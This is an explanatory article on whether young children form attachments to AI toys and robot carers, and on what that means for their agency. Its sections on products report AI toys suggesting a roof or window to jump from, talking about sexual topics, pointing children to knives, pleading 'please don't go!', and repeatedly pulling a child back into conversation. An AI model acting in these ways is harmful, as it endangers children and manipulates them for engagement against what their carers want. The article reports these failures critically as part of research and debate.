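# Children's attachment to AI caregivers and its effect on human agency

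## What attachment is and what an AI caregiver would be

In developmental psychology, attachment is a child's lasting tie to a particular figure, whom the child turns to for safety when distressed and uses as a base for exploring when calm. The psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly by thinking about babies and their mothers. An AI caregiver is an AI system in a toy, robot or app that takes over part of the comforting, supervising, talking or teaching that a carer would do. Companies now sell soft toys and small robots that hold spoken conversations with children, and some people expect AI systems to take over much more of a carer's work. Psychologists, roboticists and child advocates disagree about whether a child could become attached to an AI caregiver, and about how that would affect the child's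 own judgement and wants.

A child is attached to a caregiver, in the sense used here, when she treats that caregiver as the one who makes her safe. Suppose a three-year-old wakes from a bad dream while her father is asleep in the next room. She tells the talking bear on her pillow about the dream, it answers in a soft voice, and she goes back to sleep. This could be weak evidence of attachment, because the bear was nearer than her father and children have confided in silent bears for generations. It would be stronger evidence if her father had been sitting on the bed and she had still turned to the bear. If she did that regularly, whether she was ill, hurt or upset by a dream, she would be attached to the bear. She could like the bear, miss it and talk to it for hours without being attached to it in this sense.

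The case is invented, and the observed ones are milder. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children aged five and six who named an AI soft toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the stuffed animals and came back to it throughout the day. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he fetch an adult, and he began searching the house. The children were plainly fond of Gremmy, but much of what they did was look after it, whereas a child expects an attachment figure to provide the care.

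### How the attachment system works

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) recounts how Bowlby combined ethology, the study of animal behaviour, with the engineering theory of control systems. In his account, attachment works something like a thermostat. The child keeps track of how accessible a protective figure is. When danger or separation pushes that estimate below a set point, the system switches on and the child tries to restore contact by crying, clinging or running to the figure. These behaviours change with age (a baby can only cry, while a four-year-old can walk down the corridor), but their purpose stays the same. Once the child feels safe again, the system quietens and the child goes back to playing. Bowlby first thought the system regulated physical closeness, and later the figure's perceived availability.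 Most researchers now speak of "felt security", the child's own sense of being safe.

Attachment behavior has many triggers besides danger. Bowlby's list, as summarized by Khan and Blagrove, includes fatigue, illness, pain, hunger, alarm, unfamiliar surroundings and the attachment figure's absence or failure to respond. Several of these often occur together at bedtime, so an AI toy that a child sleeps with is a more interesting case than a tutor on a tablet.

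A child uses an attachment figure as a safe haven, to go to for comfort when distressed, and as a secure base, to explore from and return to. The child protests when separated from the figure. People outside the field tend to know about the comfort but forget the exploring. In *Strange Carers*, a 2010 commentary on robot childcare, Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt complain that even attachment researchers often forget it. They say a good secure-base figure guides the child's attention, explains things, removes obstacles, helps the child work out whether an experience was typical or a fluke, and listens to the child's explanations and refines them. They regard the growth of competence and independence as a major function of attachment.

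Children also form expectations of each carer. Attachment security is a child's confidence that the carer will be available and responsive. Petters and colleagues note that the German word for security, *Sicherheit*, also means certainty. Security is different from the strength of the attachment, though the two are easily confused. A child can be deeply attached to a mother and quite unsure of her. These expectations come from actual experience and tend to last into early adulthood, though they can be revised. They can also differ between relationships, so a child may be sure of a grandmother and unsure of a father.

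Ainsworth separated attachments from the wider class of affectional bonds, which include close ties of many sorts. Khan and Blagrove give her five criteria for an affectional bond:

1. The bond persists.
2. It is specific to one figure, whom another cannot replace.
3. It is emotionally significant.
4. The person wishes to stay near the figure or in contact with it.
5. Separation against the person's will causes distress.

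An affectional bond becomes an attachment if and only if it meets a sixth criterion, security, which means that the person seeks comfort and safety from the figure and can move away from the figure to explore. A child's bond with a rag rabbit can probably meet the first five criteria, but the sixth is harder to meet with either a rabbit or a robot. Khan and Blagrove make security the deciding criterion in their four-question test for human-robot ties.

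### The Strange Situation

Researchers usually assess a one-year-old's attachment with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure that Ainsworth devised. *Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure*, a Leiden University study, traces the method to her work with Bowlby and the psychologist William Blatz and to her own research in Uganda and Baltimore.

*Attachment and autism spectrum conditions* describes the eight short episodes of the Strange Situation in order. A carer, usually the mother, brings the baby into an unfamiliar room. The baby gets used to the room and plays while the carer is there. A stranger comes in and gradually tries to engage the baby. The carer then leaves the baby with the stranger. In the first reunion, the carer returns and the stranger leaves. The carer leaves again, and this time the baby is alone. The stranger returns and responds to whatever the baby seems to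 need. Finally, the carer returns for the second reunion and the stranger leaves.

Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton (1971), in *Individual Differences in Strange Situational Behaviour of One Year Olds*, described a balance that favours exploration in the opening episodes and shifts towards attachment behaviour as each separation adds stress. Ainsworth and Bell (1970), in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, had found roughly this pattern in 56 white, middle-class infants just under a year old, who explored less, and cried and searched more, when their mothers were gone than when they were present.

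Most of the information comes from the reunions. In *Exploring Associations Between Infant Attachment, Maternal Sensitivity, and Attention to Maternal Emotion*, which follows the standard coding, two trained observers rated each baby on seven-point scales for seeking closeness, keeping contact, resisting and avoiding. Ainsworth originally sorted babies into three main groups. In her 1979 summary, secure babies use the mother as a base before she leaves, are likely to be distressed when she goes, and seek contact or at least interaction when she returns. Mary Main and Judith Solomon later added a coding system for a fourth group, the disorganised. The shares below come from 560 children seen at 15 months, in *Disorganization, COMT, and Children's Social Behavior*. The remaining 4% or so were unclassifiable or had no usable data.

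| Pattern | What the baby does when the mother returns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Seeks contact, closeness or interaction, then settles | 60% |
| Avoidant | Turns away from her or ignores her | 14.3% |
| Ambivalent (also "resistant") | Wants contact and resists it | 8.75% |
| Disorganised | Has no coherent strategy: may freeze, seem afraid of her, or cry for her and then back away | 12.9% |

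Researchers assume that babies in all four groups are attached to their mothers. The procedure classifies the quality of that attachment but does not test whether it exists, so the results would be hard to interpret if a robot took the mother's place. A baby who ignored the robot when it returned would look avoidant, but might simply not care about it.

The classifications are also less informative about individual children than about groups. *Attachment Goes to Court* (Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement by about seventy attachment researchers, warns family courts against drawing conclusions about one child from group averages. The researchers disagreed about whether assessments of attachment quality should inform custody decisions at all.

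### What makes a figure primary

A child's primary attachment figure is the one the child prefers over all others when frightened, hurt or tired. Bowlby often wrote as though children become attached to one person or a very few. Petters and colleagues report that the field has moved to "relative uniqueness", the view that a child may have more than one or two attachment figures, but far fewer of them than friends, neighbours and well-wishers.

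Forslund and colleagues describe how, under the older picture, courts came to look for a single "psychological parent", and some US states required judges to recognise one. Attachment theory seemed to support this because early studies had typically examined only the parent who stayed at home, usually the mother. The consensus statement instead treats a network of attachment relationships as a benefit to the child. If that is right, an AI could become a minor attachment figure without replacing a parent. The worry about displacement (the loss of time, comfort-seeking or closeness with people because an AI takes their place) would then need separate evidence.

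The number of hours a caregiver spends with a child is a poor guide to whether the child will prefer them. Khan and Blagrove point to the first longitudinal study of how attachments form, in which infants did not reliably prefer the person who gave most of their routine care. An AI could look after a child for most of the day, and the child might still go straight to the father who gets home at six. An AI teddy bear that is switched on for half an hour at night could in principle matter more to the child than that short time suggests.

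### Three levels of AI care, and what is on sale

AI care could mean a toy or companion that a child talks to, a part-time minder, or a main carer. These roles are very different, but arguments about one often turn into arguments about another. A minder would supervise and occupy the child for limited periods under a parent's direction. Petters and colleagues compare this role to that of a nurse who works under a doctor but has a good deal of independence in some matters, with a clear protocol for alerting the person in charge and handing back control. A main carer would do most of the daily work of raising the child, with no adult regularly in charge.

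AI toys and companions are now on sale. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, covers Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a small robot. Each connects to the internet, recognises speech and uses a chatbot to generate its replies. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report, including a $120 stuffed panda.

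Unlike a doll with recorded phrases, these toys give contingent responses, which depend on what the child has just done. Such a response may still miss what the child needs. University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* gives the example of a three-year-old who offered a toy an imaginary present. The toy replied, "I can't open the present," and then changed the subject.

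Makers sell the toys as teachers, friends and a way to get children off screens. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) quotes some of the pitches, including "endless conversation" for Grem and "say goodbye to screens" for Bondu. At a Senate hearing in January 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn criticized a Miko toy for lines such as "I'm your best friend" and "please don't go!" Common Sense Media found that advertisements for some toys labeled 13+ show children aged three to eight. It also found that some makers promote their toys as always available but cap free use at 30 hours a month, which gives parents a reason to keep paying once their child is fond of the toy.

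Much of the public alarm about AI toys concerns what they say. Carley (2026) reported in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that the groups made this appeal in November 2026, after tests in which toys engaged in sexual talk and told users where to find knives and matches. Manufacturers may be able to fix these serious failures, but doing so would not settle the question of attachment. It might make the question more pressing, since parents would have less reason to take the toys away.

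The best figures for young children come from Robb and Mann (2026), *AI in the Toy Box*, a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to age eight. Among parents of children under five, 12% owned an AI toy, compared with 19% among parents of five- to eight-year-olds. Klein puts overall ownership at 15%, with another 10% who "definitely plan to" buy one. Ownership is probably higher now, because the survey ran in the first week of December 2025, before that Christmas and the year of sales since. It also excluded general voice assistants such as Alexa. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports a British poll in which half of children aged 16 and under had an AI toy or device, but the poll used a much looser definition that included smart tablets. AI learning tools are more widely used than AI toys. THE Journal's *Research*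 (2025) covers an earlier Common Sense Media survey in which 29% of parents with a child of eight or under said the child had used AI for school-related learning.

Robb and Mann found that 56% of parents were against having an AI companion for their child and 19% were at least somewhat in favour. Among parents whose children used an AI toy daily, 48% showed some interest. This may be because parents who like the idea buy the toys, or because parents come to like it after watching their child play, but one survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

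Older children usually use an ordinary chatbot. Nearly half of US 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds, and 26% of the age group use AI at least weekly, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Those figures come from an October census in which Common Sense Media (2026) asked 1,211 children and teenagers about their free time. Common Sense Media's March survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found a higher rate of chatbot use in the same age group, 58%, probably because Common Sense Media asked about any use, including schoolwork.

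Use on this scale is weak evidence of attachment. Only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI enjoyed it "a lot". The March survey included questions more relevant to whether children treat AI as a safe haven. In that survey, 73% of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would take a question about their health or body to an adult first, and 12% to a chatbot. Among daily AI users, 27% would go to a chatbot first. Of the children who had talked to an AI about their feelings, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. These children are older, some of them nearly adults, and wanting an answer about one's health is different from wanting comfort. Still, the daily users would be worth following up for early signs of a safe haven.

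If part-time minders exist at all, they are AI toys that parents use for minding, though the makers sell them for something else. Common Sense Media found that 23% of parents were likely to use AI toys in place of screen time, presumably sometimes while they are busy. The incident with Gremmy's battery shows how far such a toy is from a real minder, which would have called the parent.

Nobody has documented a child whose main carer is a machine. The nearest thing is a forecast by the paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind. According to Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide*, robotics companies are piloting robots that offer elderly people companionship, surveillance and emergency alerts, and Suskind writes that similar robots could one day care for children. Much of the argument about AI caregivers is therefore extrapolated from children raised by people and children who play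 with much simpler machines. There is little research even on toys. The Cambridge researchers found seven earlier studies, according to a news article in JMIR, a digital health journal, and all seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, before large language models spread. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that when the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs and reports on children and AI, 5.26% of them dealt with relationships and attachment. Given the number reviewed, that is probably two documents.

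### A child's agency, and three positions

Agency is the capacity to form, examine and act on one's own judgements and wants, and to change one's situation. A three-year-old already has some agency: she can refuse a coat, insist that her brother is wrong, or go and fetch someone. She must also constantly defer to others, taking their word or direction in place of her own judgement, because she cannot find out for herself, for example, which berries are poisonous. Deference at this age is not a loss of agency, but the capacity should grow, so that at ten she can doubt what she believed at three and get out of an arrangement that does not suit her. A good secure base helps with this, if Petters and colleagues are right about its purpose. Carers also constantly shape what children want, mostly without harm, and theories of autonomy differ over when this reduces children's autonomy.

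One position in the debate is that a machine cannot meet a young child's needs, however well it talks. Another is that machines can help with care as long as the child's attachments stay with people. The third is that a machine that succeeded as a caregiver would be dangerous, because a child who loved it would believe it and want what it encouraged. Whoever controlled the AI would then gain power over that child and, in time, over a generation raised the same way.

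## The case that a machine cannot meet a young child's needs

In 2010 the best childcare robots could recognise a few faces and respond to simple spoken commands. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, asked what would happen if parents came to rely on machines like these. The Sharkeys, at the University of Sheffield, did not object to robots as toys or in classrooms. They worried about regular or near-exclusive care of children up to the age of five. They quoted online customer reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot, including one from a mother who walked into the playroom at one in the morning and found her 18-month-old asleep, still dressed, curled around the plastic robot. (The Sharkeys could not authenticate the reviews, and some of them read like jokes.)

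Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Young children readily treat robots as social beings, so a child left with a robot will come to believe that she has a relationship with it.
2. A robot can respond contingently to a child without responding appropriately.
3. Children become securely attached to carers who respond appropriately, and that takes a grasp of why the child is upset.
4. So a child in the near-exclusive care of a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

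The evidence that children treat robots socially was already fairly good. The Sharkeys describe an experiment in which preschoolers played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. The children described the two similarly when asked, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. In another study, children aged five to thirteen met Kismet, a robot built at MIT. When it failed to answer them, they said it was deaf, shy or asleep, and they still thought of it as a possible friend after the researchers had shown them the machinery. This falls some way short of attachment, and the Sharkeys note that roboticists use words like "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do.

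A response can be contingent on a child's behaviour without being appropriate to it. A crying child may have lost a toy, or someone may have abused her. She may be very upset about something small because her parents argued the night before. A robot that classified her face as sad and told her to cheer up would be responding to her without identifying what was wrong.

### Sensitivity and mind-mindedness

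The robot lacks what Ainsworth called maternal sensitivity, a term researchers apply to any main carer. Müller, Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, give her definition as the ability to perceive a baby's signals, interpret them correctly, and respond promptly and adequately. Ainsworth observed that mothers of insecurely attached babies tended to misread their babies' signals. They tried to socialise with a hungry baby, play with a tired one, or feed one who wanted company. All of these responses were contingent on the baby's behaviour, which is why the Sharkeys thought a robot could hold a child's attention and still leave her insecure.

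Mind-mindedness, a related idea from the psychologist Elizabeth Meins and her colleagues, is a parent's tendency to treat a baby as an individual with a mind, not merely as a creature with needs to satisfy. A mind-minded father whose daughter throws her spoon might say that she is cross because he stopped the game. Meins and colleagues found that mothers' comments of this kind predicted how securely attached their babies were at 12 months. The Sharkeys doubted that a machine without a mind could do the same.

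Sensitivity probably helps to make children's attachments secure. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, cite experiments in high-risk groups in which programmes to improve parents' care also made the children's attachments more secure. However, *Parental and infant predictors of infant anger and fear reactivity* (2026) reports no link between mothers' sensitivity and how readily their babies became angry or afraid. The researchers suspected that a short play session partly reflects how tired the mother is that day, and that mind-mindedness, which they assessed by interview, may be a steadier measure.

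The step from insensitive care to a disorder is the weakest in the argument. Insecure attachment is common, and more than a third of the 15-month-olds in the large sample described earlier were avoidant, ambivalent or disorganised. Reactive attachment disorder, the diagnosis the Sharkeys had in mind, is much rarer. By their definition, a child with the disorder either fails to start or respond to social contact, or is indiscriminately friendly. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, researchers have found such disorders mainly in children who suffered abuse or severe neglect, or who had no consistent carer in their first months or years. A clumsy robot that was always there would at least be consistent, so it would be likely to produce a disorder only if, for the child, it amounted to having no carer at all.

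Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledged that they had no direct evidence, and they thought it would be unethical to get any by experiment. They judged that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television, but they did not know whether harm increases gradually from short daily use to exclusive care by a robot.

### What the Romanian orphanages show

The best evidence on children who had almost no individual care comes from Romania, and writers on AI toys still cite it. Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, trace research on the harm that institutions do back to the 1940s. Comparisons of children who left institutions with children who stayed can mislead, because if adoptive parents chose the healthier babies, the children left behind would have done worse anyway.

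*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children at random, by drawing names from a hat, to foster care or continued institutional care. From April 2001, the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest. The children were 6 to 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months. Half went to foster families whom the researchers had found and trained, and half stayed in the institutions. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison group. The most recent follow-up, at age 16, finished in 2018.

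Conditions in the institutions were bad. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review, gives a ratio of twelve children to each carer. Zeanah and colleagues found serious disturbances of attachment in the institutionalised children on every measure they used. They also found that, within the institutions, quality of care was related to whether a child had formed an attachment, even after they allowed for differences in cognitive level.

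Foster care helped only partly. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the fostered children's cognitive scores had improved by age four but remained below those of children who had never left their families. After the move, withdrawn behaviour faded faster than indiscriminate friendliness. At 16, the fostered group were less irritable than the children assigned to stay in institutions, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. These differences may well understate the harm of institutional care, because the researchers did not stop anyone from leaving. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many of the children assigned to stay were living in some kind of family by about age 12.

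Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025), in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, conclude that children need social nurture as well as food, water and shelter. The trial is strong evidence for that, but much weaker evidence about whether a responsive machine could provide it. A child who moved from an institution to a foster family gained at once a particular person to look after her, someone to hold her and far more conversation, and the trial cannot separate the effects. A good talking robot could supply the conversation and be there every night, but nothing now on sale could hold her. Children who own AI toys also have families. Nelson and colleagues say that infants fail to form attachments only under extreme neglect or deprivation, so a child who spent her days with a machine and her evenings with loving parents would very likely still become attached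 to her parents.

The Sharkeys accepted that a robot would be better than nothing in a place like the Romanian orphanages, but they thought it should be a last resort, partly because Harlow's baby monkeys had clung to cloth mothers and still grown up socially abnormal. They also feared that institutions short of money would use the "better than nothing" argument to justify buying robots when they needed staff.

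The point about timing does carry over from Bucharest. Nelson and colleagues think there is a sensitive period for forming a secure attachment, a stretch of early life when experience has an especially strong effect and after which recovery is difficult and perhaps partial. If machine care did deprive a baby of something important, her parents could not count on making it up to her later. That is a good reason for caution with babies in particular, but it doesn't show that machine care would deprive them of anything.

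### Gabbo, and what better AI would fix

In March 2026 the Cambridge researchers Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson reported on children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio that was far more fluent than anything the Sharkeys had seen. Sim writes in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* that the children were three to five years old and that the toy contained an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers filmed 14 children with it at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help conversation. They also surveyed early-years staff and held focus groups and workshops with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

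The children hugged the toy Gabbo, kissed it and told it they loved it, but its replies were often poor. The University of Cambridge reports that when a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to follow "the guidelines provided". It mistook parents' voices for the child's and sometimes ignored interruptions, and several children became visibly frustrated. Goodacre worries that a child may take a feeling to the toy instead of to a grown-up and get comfort from neither.

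These examples come from only 14 children and one toy. The researchers deliberately kept the study small so they could watch the play closely. The families came from disadvantaged areas, and the filmed sessions did not test attachment or later development, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate of harm. Goodacre also acknowledges that the hugs and declarations of love may simply reflect children's vivid imaginations.

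The two worst replies look like faults that engineers can fix. When the child expressed sadness, Gabbo's main failure was not hearing the word. The reply about guidelines reads like stray text meant for an adult user. A current chatbot that had heard the three-year-old correctly would probably have asked what was wrong.

This matters for the Sharkeys' argument, because much of it rested on what machines of their day could not do. They thought that an appropriate response needed common-sense reasoning over a possibly infinite range of circumstances, and that it would be extremely hard to find rules a robot could follow to get there. Language models do not depend on anyone finding the rules. They can suggest half a dozen reasons why a four-year-old might cry at bedtime, and they can produce mind-minded remarks without effort. (Whether those remarks would fit the particular child is another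 matter, and a remark that doesn't fit is presumably not much use to her.)

Two parts of the argument hold up better. The first is that understanding the causes of a child's moods requires context. A chatbot in a teddy bear cannot know about last night's row unless it was listening, so it would have to monitor the household almost constantly. The Sharkeys, who also worried about robots recording a child's entire life, would have been unlikely to welcome that. The second is that babies can't say what is wrong and usually need physical help. If a baby's foot is caught in a blanket, a machine without hands can't free it, even if it understands the problem.

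### A machine that responds too well

The newer version of the case begins from nearly the opposite worry. In *Scientists issue urgent warning about AI and young children*, published in September 2025, Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, nineteen researchers in all, warned about using AI with children up to three. Several of them gave their reasons in the commentary that uses the orphanages as evidence. A baby and her carer communicate through touch, smell, eye contact and voice, supported by hormones such as oxytocin, and a chatbot has no body to do this with. Human timing is also irregular, and Roche and colleagues say that the social brain responds to that irregularity and not to mechanical precision. People also get tired and cross, whereas a partner with endless patience gives a child little practice in handling her own or other people's difficult feelings.

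Animal research gives some support to the point about bodies. Nelson and colleagues describe the work of Myron Hofer, who studied separately the things a mother rat provides (her milk, warmth, smell and movement) and found that each regulated the pup's physiology. He called them "hidden regulators" because watching the animals did not reveal them. If human carers regulate babies in similar ways, an engineer who copied everything a good mother appears to do could still leave something out. This is a real concern when a robot is a baby's main carer, but a slight one when a five-year-old who gets plenty of hugs also has a talking toy bear.

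Suskind's book *Human Raised* (2026) argues that a machine cannot meet a young child's needs. It builds on psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, that young children's brains are primed to learn through social interaction. Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen, for example. Suskind thinks AI can open this gate, though television could not, because AI responds to the child. Her earlier essay, *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids* (2025), cites evidence that six-month-old babies respond to robots in some of the ways they respond to people. She thinks this makes AI both a promising teacher and a risky one.

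Suskind's name for the risk is "artificial attachment". On Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, she explained it as the fear that children whom machines partly raise will expect everyone to be as responsive as the machines are. She told the story of Arthur, a colleague's son who did not speak. His mother kept misunderstanding him when he wanted water, so he invented a way of clearing his throat to ask for it, and she gradually learned what it meant. For Suskind the misunderstanding was part of his education. He found out that his mother might not understand him straight away, and that he could try something else and get through to her. A machine that decoded him at once would have spared him the trouble and the lesson. (It would also have got him his water, and a child who struggles to make himself understood all day might reasonably prefer that.)

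Other people also have wants of their own. In the Brookings webinar *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek gave the examples of a child who has to wait because another child reached the swing first, and one whose parent insists on stopping in the vegetable aisle. A machine's makers could have it act tired or busy, but it would have nothing of its own at stake in a disagreement with the child.

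Better AI does not answer this objection, because a more capable system would misread the child less often and comply more smoothly, which is what Suskind and Hirsh-Pasek fear. Suskind expects companies to try building in some friction. She said in the same webinar that so much about natural friction remains unknown that engineered friction would probably not match it. In *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?* she goes further and suspects that even a perfect imitation of imperfect care would lack something essential.

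She presents this as a suspicion and supports it mainly with an analogy, which Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) recounts. In the nineteenth century the chemist Justus von Liebig devised one of the first infant formulas, and when a French physician tried it on four newborns, all of them died within days. The story is a good warning against trusting the first version of a substitute, but chemists later improved infant formula, and many healthy children have since grown up on it.

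### The evidence on mismatch and repair

The claim that children learn from misunderstandings has better support than the claim that only people can provide them. The first claim comes largely from the psychologist Edward Tronick, who proposed that babies and carers constantly fall out of step and get back into it. The baby looks away just as her father leans in, or she wants quiet and he wants to play. Each mismatch is mildly stressful for her, but the stress passes when one of them adjusts. Tronick called this reparation, and thought babies gradually learn to manage their own distress by going through it many times with someone's help.

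Researchers often study repair with Tronick's still-face procedure, which takes about six minutes. A mother plays face to face with her baby for two minutes, keeps her face blank and does not respond for two more, then starts playing again. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains that babies from about two months old look at their mother less and show less pleasure while her face is still. They therefore seem to expect a response by that age.

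Müller and colleagues used the procedure with 58 mothers, 22 of whom had an anxiety disorder, and their babies, aged three to eight months. They timed how long each pair took, once play resumed, to reach a moment when both were positively engaged (a repair). They then assessed the children in the Strange Situation at one to two years. Pairs whose child was later insecure had taken longer to repair and had been 48% less likely to achieve a repair. A mother's anxiety disorder also strongly predicted insecurity.

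This small study cannot prove that slow repair caused the insecurity. It also measures how quickly a pair recovers, so on its own it suggests only that quick recovery is good, and a very responsive machine might recover very quickly. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that bears directly on Suskind's claim. Moderate contingency between mother and baby predicted secure attachment, while low and high contingency both predicted insecurity. That fits the idea that a carer can be too closely in step with a child. It may also be that mothers who track every movement are anxious, and that the harm comes from their anxiety, which an AI tracking a baby just as closely would not have.

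If a moderate amount of mismatch is best for a child, the toys now on sale fall short in the way the Sharkeys predicted. Gabbo's problem was that it did not repair its many mismatches. A later toy might be too smooth, as Suskind fears, but engineers could aim for a moderate amount of mismatch, and the research does not show that they would fail. Suskind also holds that developing brains do not distinguish artificial from human partners as long as the partner responds. If that is right, it is hard to see why a baby would gain less from a well-timed artificial misunderstanding than from a real one. Most likely, the baby would lack something else, such as touch or the experience of changing someone who is also changing her.

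A child does not need friction from every partner. After an hour with an agreeable toy bear, she still has to deal with a brother who won't share and a mother who has to get to work. The hour would do harm only if it replaced time with people or changed what she expected of them. Hirsh-Pasek calls the second possibility "derailment" and says its effects are unknown. She and her colleagues are studying whether children take such machines for real social partners. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found little or no evidence about the toys' effects on development.

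Suskind's advice is therefore milder than some of her metaphors. She tells parents to avoid AI toys for play, but she does not think ten minutes with one will ruin a child's future, and she accepts limited uses that involve an adult. On Big Brains she described a randomised study by her Chicago colleague Sarah Sebo, in which children who read aloud to a robot showed less physical stress than children who read to a person. Suskind could imagine such a robot helping a struggling reader get started, as long as the child went on to read to people.

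## The case that AI can help with care while children stay attached to people

In their 2010 reply to the Sharkeys, Petters and colleagues proposed something close to a robot that gets a struggling reader started and then leaves her to read to people. They agreed that robots would make bad sole carers. But they expected a child with a part-time robot to stay attached to her parents, and thought the robot would matter much less to her than her parents would.

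Whether a child bonds with a carer at all is a separate question from how secure she is within that bond. A robot minder in a house with loving parents doesn't take away the child's chance to bond, so the worry in that case is mainly about how secure the bond is.

Petters and colleagues thought that if the robot acted as nurse and the parent as doctor, a child would get used to the robot, form some expectations of it and perhaps run to it when upset, "if only to activate a call to the parent". They doubted that she would see it as a unique individual, use it as a base for complex exploration or grieve when it was gone. Only her tie to the main human carer would then count as an attachment, and the quality of human care would probably decide how she developed.

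How the parents used the robot would also affect the child. A mother whose robot fetches her whenever her son cries may seem more available to him than she would without it. If she uses it to avoid him, he will probably notice as he gets older. Petters and colleagues expected this to affect him more than the quality of the robot's care.

This was a forecast, made without any studies of children who lived with a robot minder. The doubts about exploring and grief have held up better, but other parts are now out of date. Common Sense Media found that AI toys now remember earlier conversations and use the child's name. The two children who named their toy Gremmy seem to have treated it as a particular individual.

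### Helping a child explore

Petters and colleagues list ten things a good secure base does for an exploring child. Suppose a four-year-old turns over a stone and finds a beetle. Her father points to it, looks pleased, shows her it is safe to touch gently, and moves some broken glass out of her way. When the beetle runs under a log, he helps her roll the log over so the hunt can go on, and he suggests looking at the beetle's underside, which she might have missed. He tells her what it is and how its wing cases work, and says whether most beetles are that colour. Then he asks why she thinks it is shiny, and builds on her answer.

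Attachment can build independence through afternoons like this. After enough of them, the girl can turn over stones by herself and has had some practice forming and defending a view. A machine that did part of this work well could add to her agency.

In 2010 Petters and colleagues thought these skills were almost too abstract to put into software, and they expected a robot's job to get harder as the child grew. Language models have more or less reversed that pattern, because a chatbot can discuss beetles with a ten-year-old, but a talking soft toy looking after a younger child cannot move the glass.

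Current AI toys sometimes respond badly. When a Common Sense Media tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, asked Miko 3 where else to jump from besides a bunk bed, it suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window". Better models should make such replies rarer. A harder problem is that children use a secure base by leaving it to explore, and a toy may keep trying to draw them back. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent repeated messages to restart the conversation. A father who called his daughter back every time she wandered off would be a poor secure base, even if he answered her questions well.

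### Bryson's forecast about the market

In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that no company would want to be liable for harm to a child. She therefore expected makers to sell bright, appealing robots as toys or monitors, play down what they could do, and include disclaimers telling parents not to rely on them for supervision.

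Parents would discover for themselves that robots kept children busy, as they had with television. Most would ignore the medical guidelines, but they would not assume that the machine provided enough care. A responsible adult would still have to be near enough to handle an emergency. Robots would change how much else that adult could get done, or how many children she could manage without exhaustion. (Bryson did worry that some children would come to prefer machines for their predictability.)

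For some years the market went roughly as Bryson predicted. NEC had introduced a "Childcare Robot" in 2005, but Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, found that later companies preferred to call such products companions or home robots and mentioned childcare only in the small print. Avatar Mind was more open in 2016, when its founder recommended iPal, a robot for children aged three to eight, for the time between the end of school and the parents' return from work. British newspapers criticised the idea, and the company later removed a page from its English website about monitoring a child remotely while the parents were away. Jones thought the removal looked like damage limitation. Bad publicity, more than fear of a lawsuit, seems to have had the effect Bryson expected.

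The marketing of 2025 and 2026 fits only half of the forecast. Makers do sell the machines as toys, and Curio says it encourages parents to monitor conversations, but makers do not undersell their products. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) gives Miko's tagline as "Built to be your new best friend", and Rethinking Schools' *AI Under 6* quotes another tagline, "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship." Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, criticizes companies in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) for presenting AI toys as safe and healthy and marketing them to children as young as infants.

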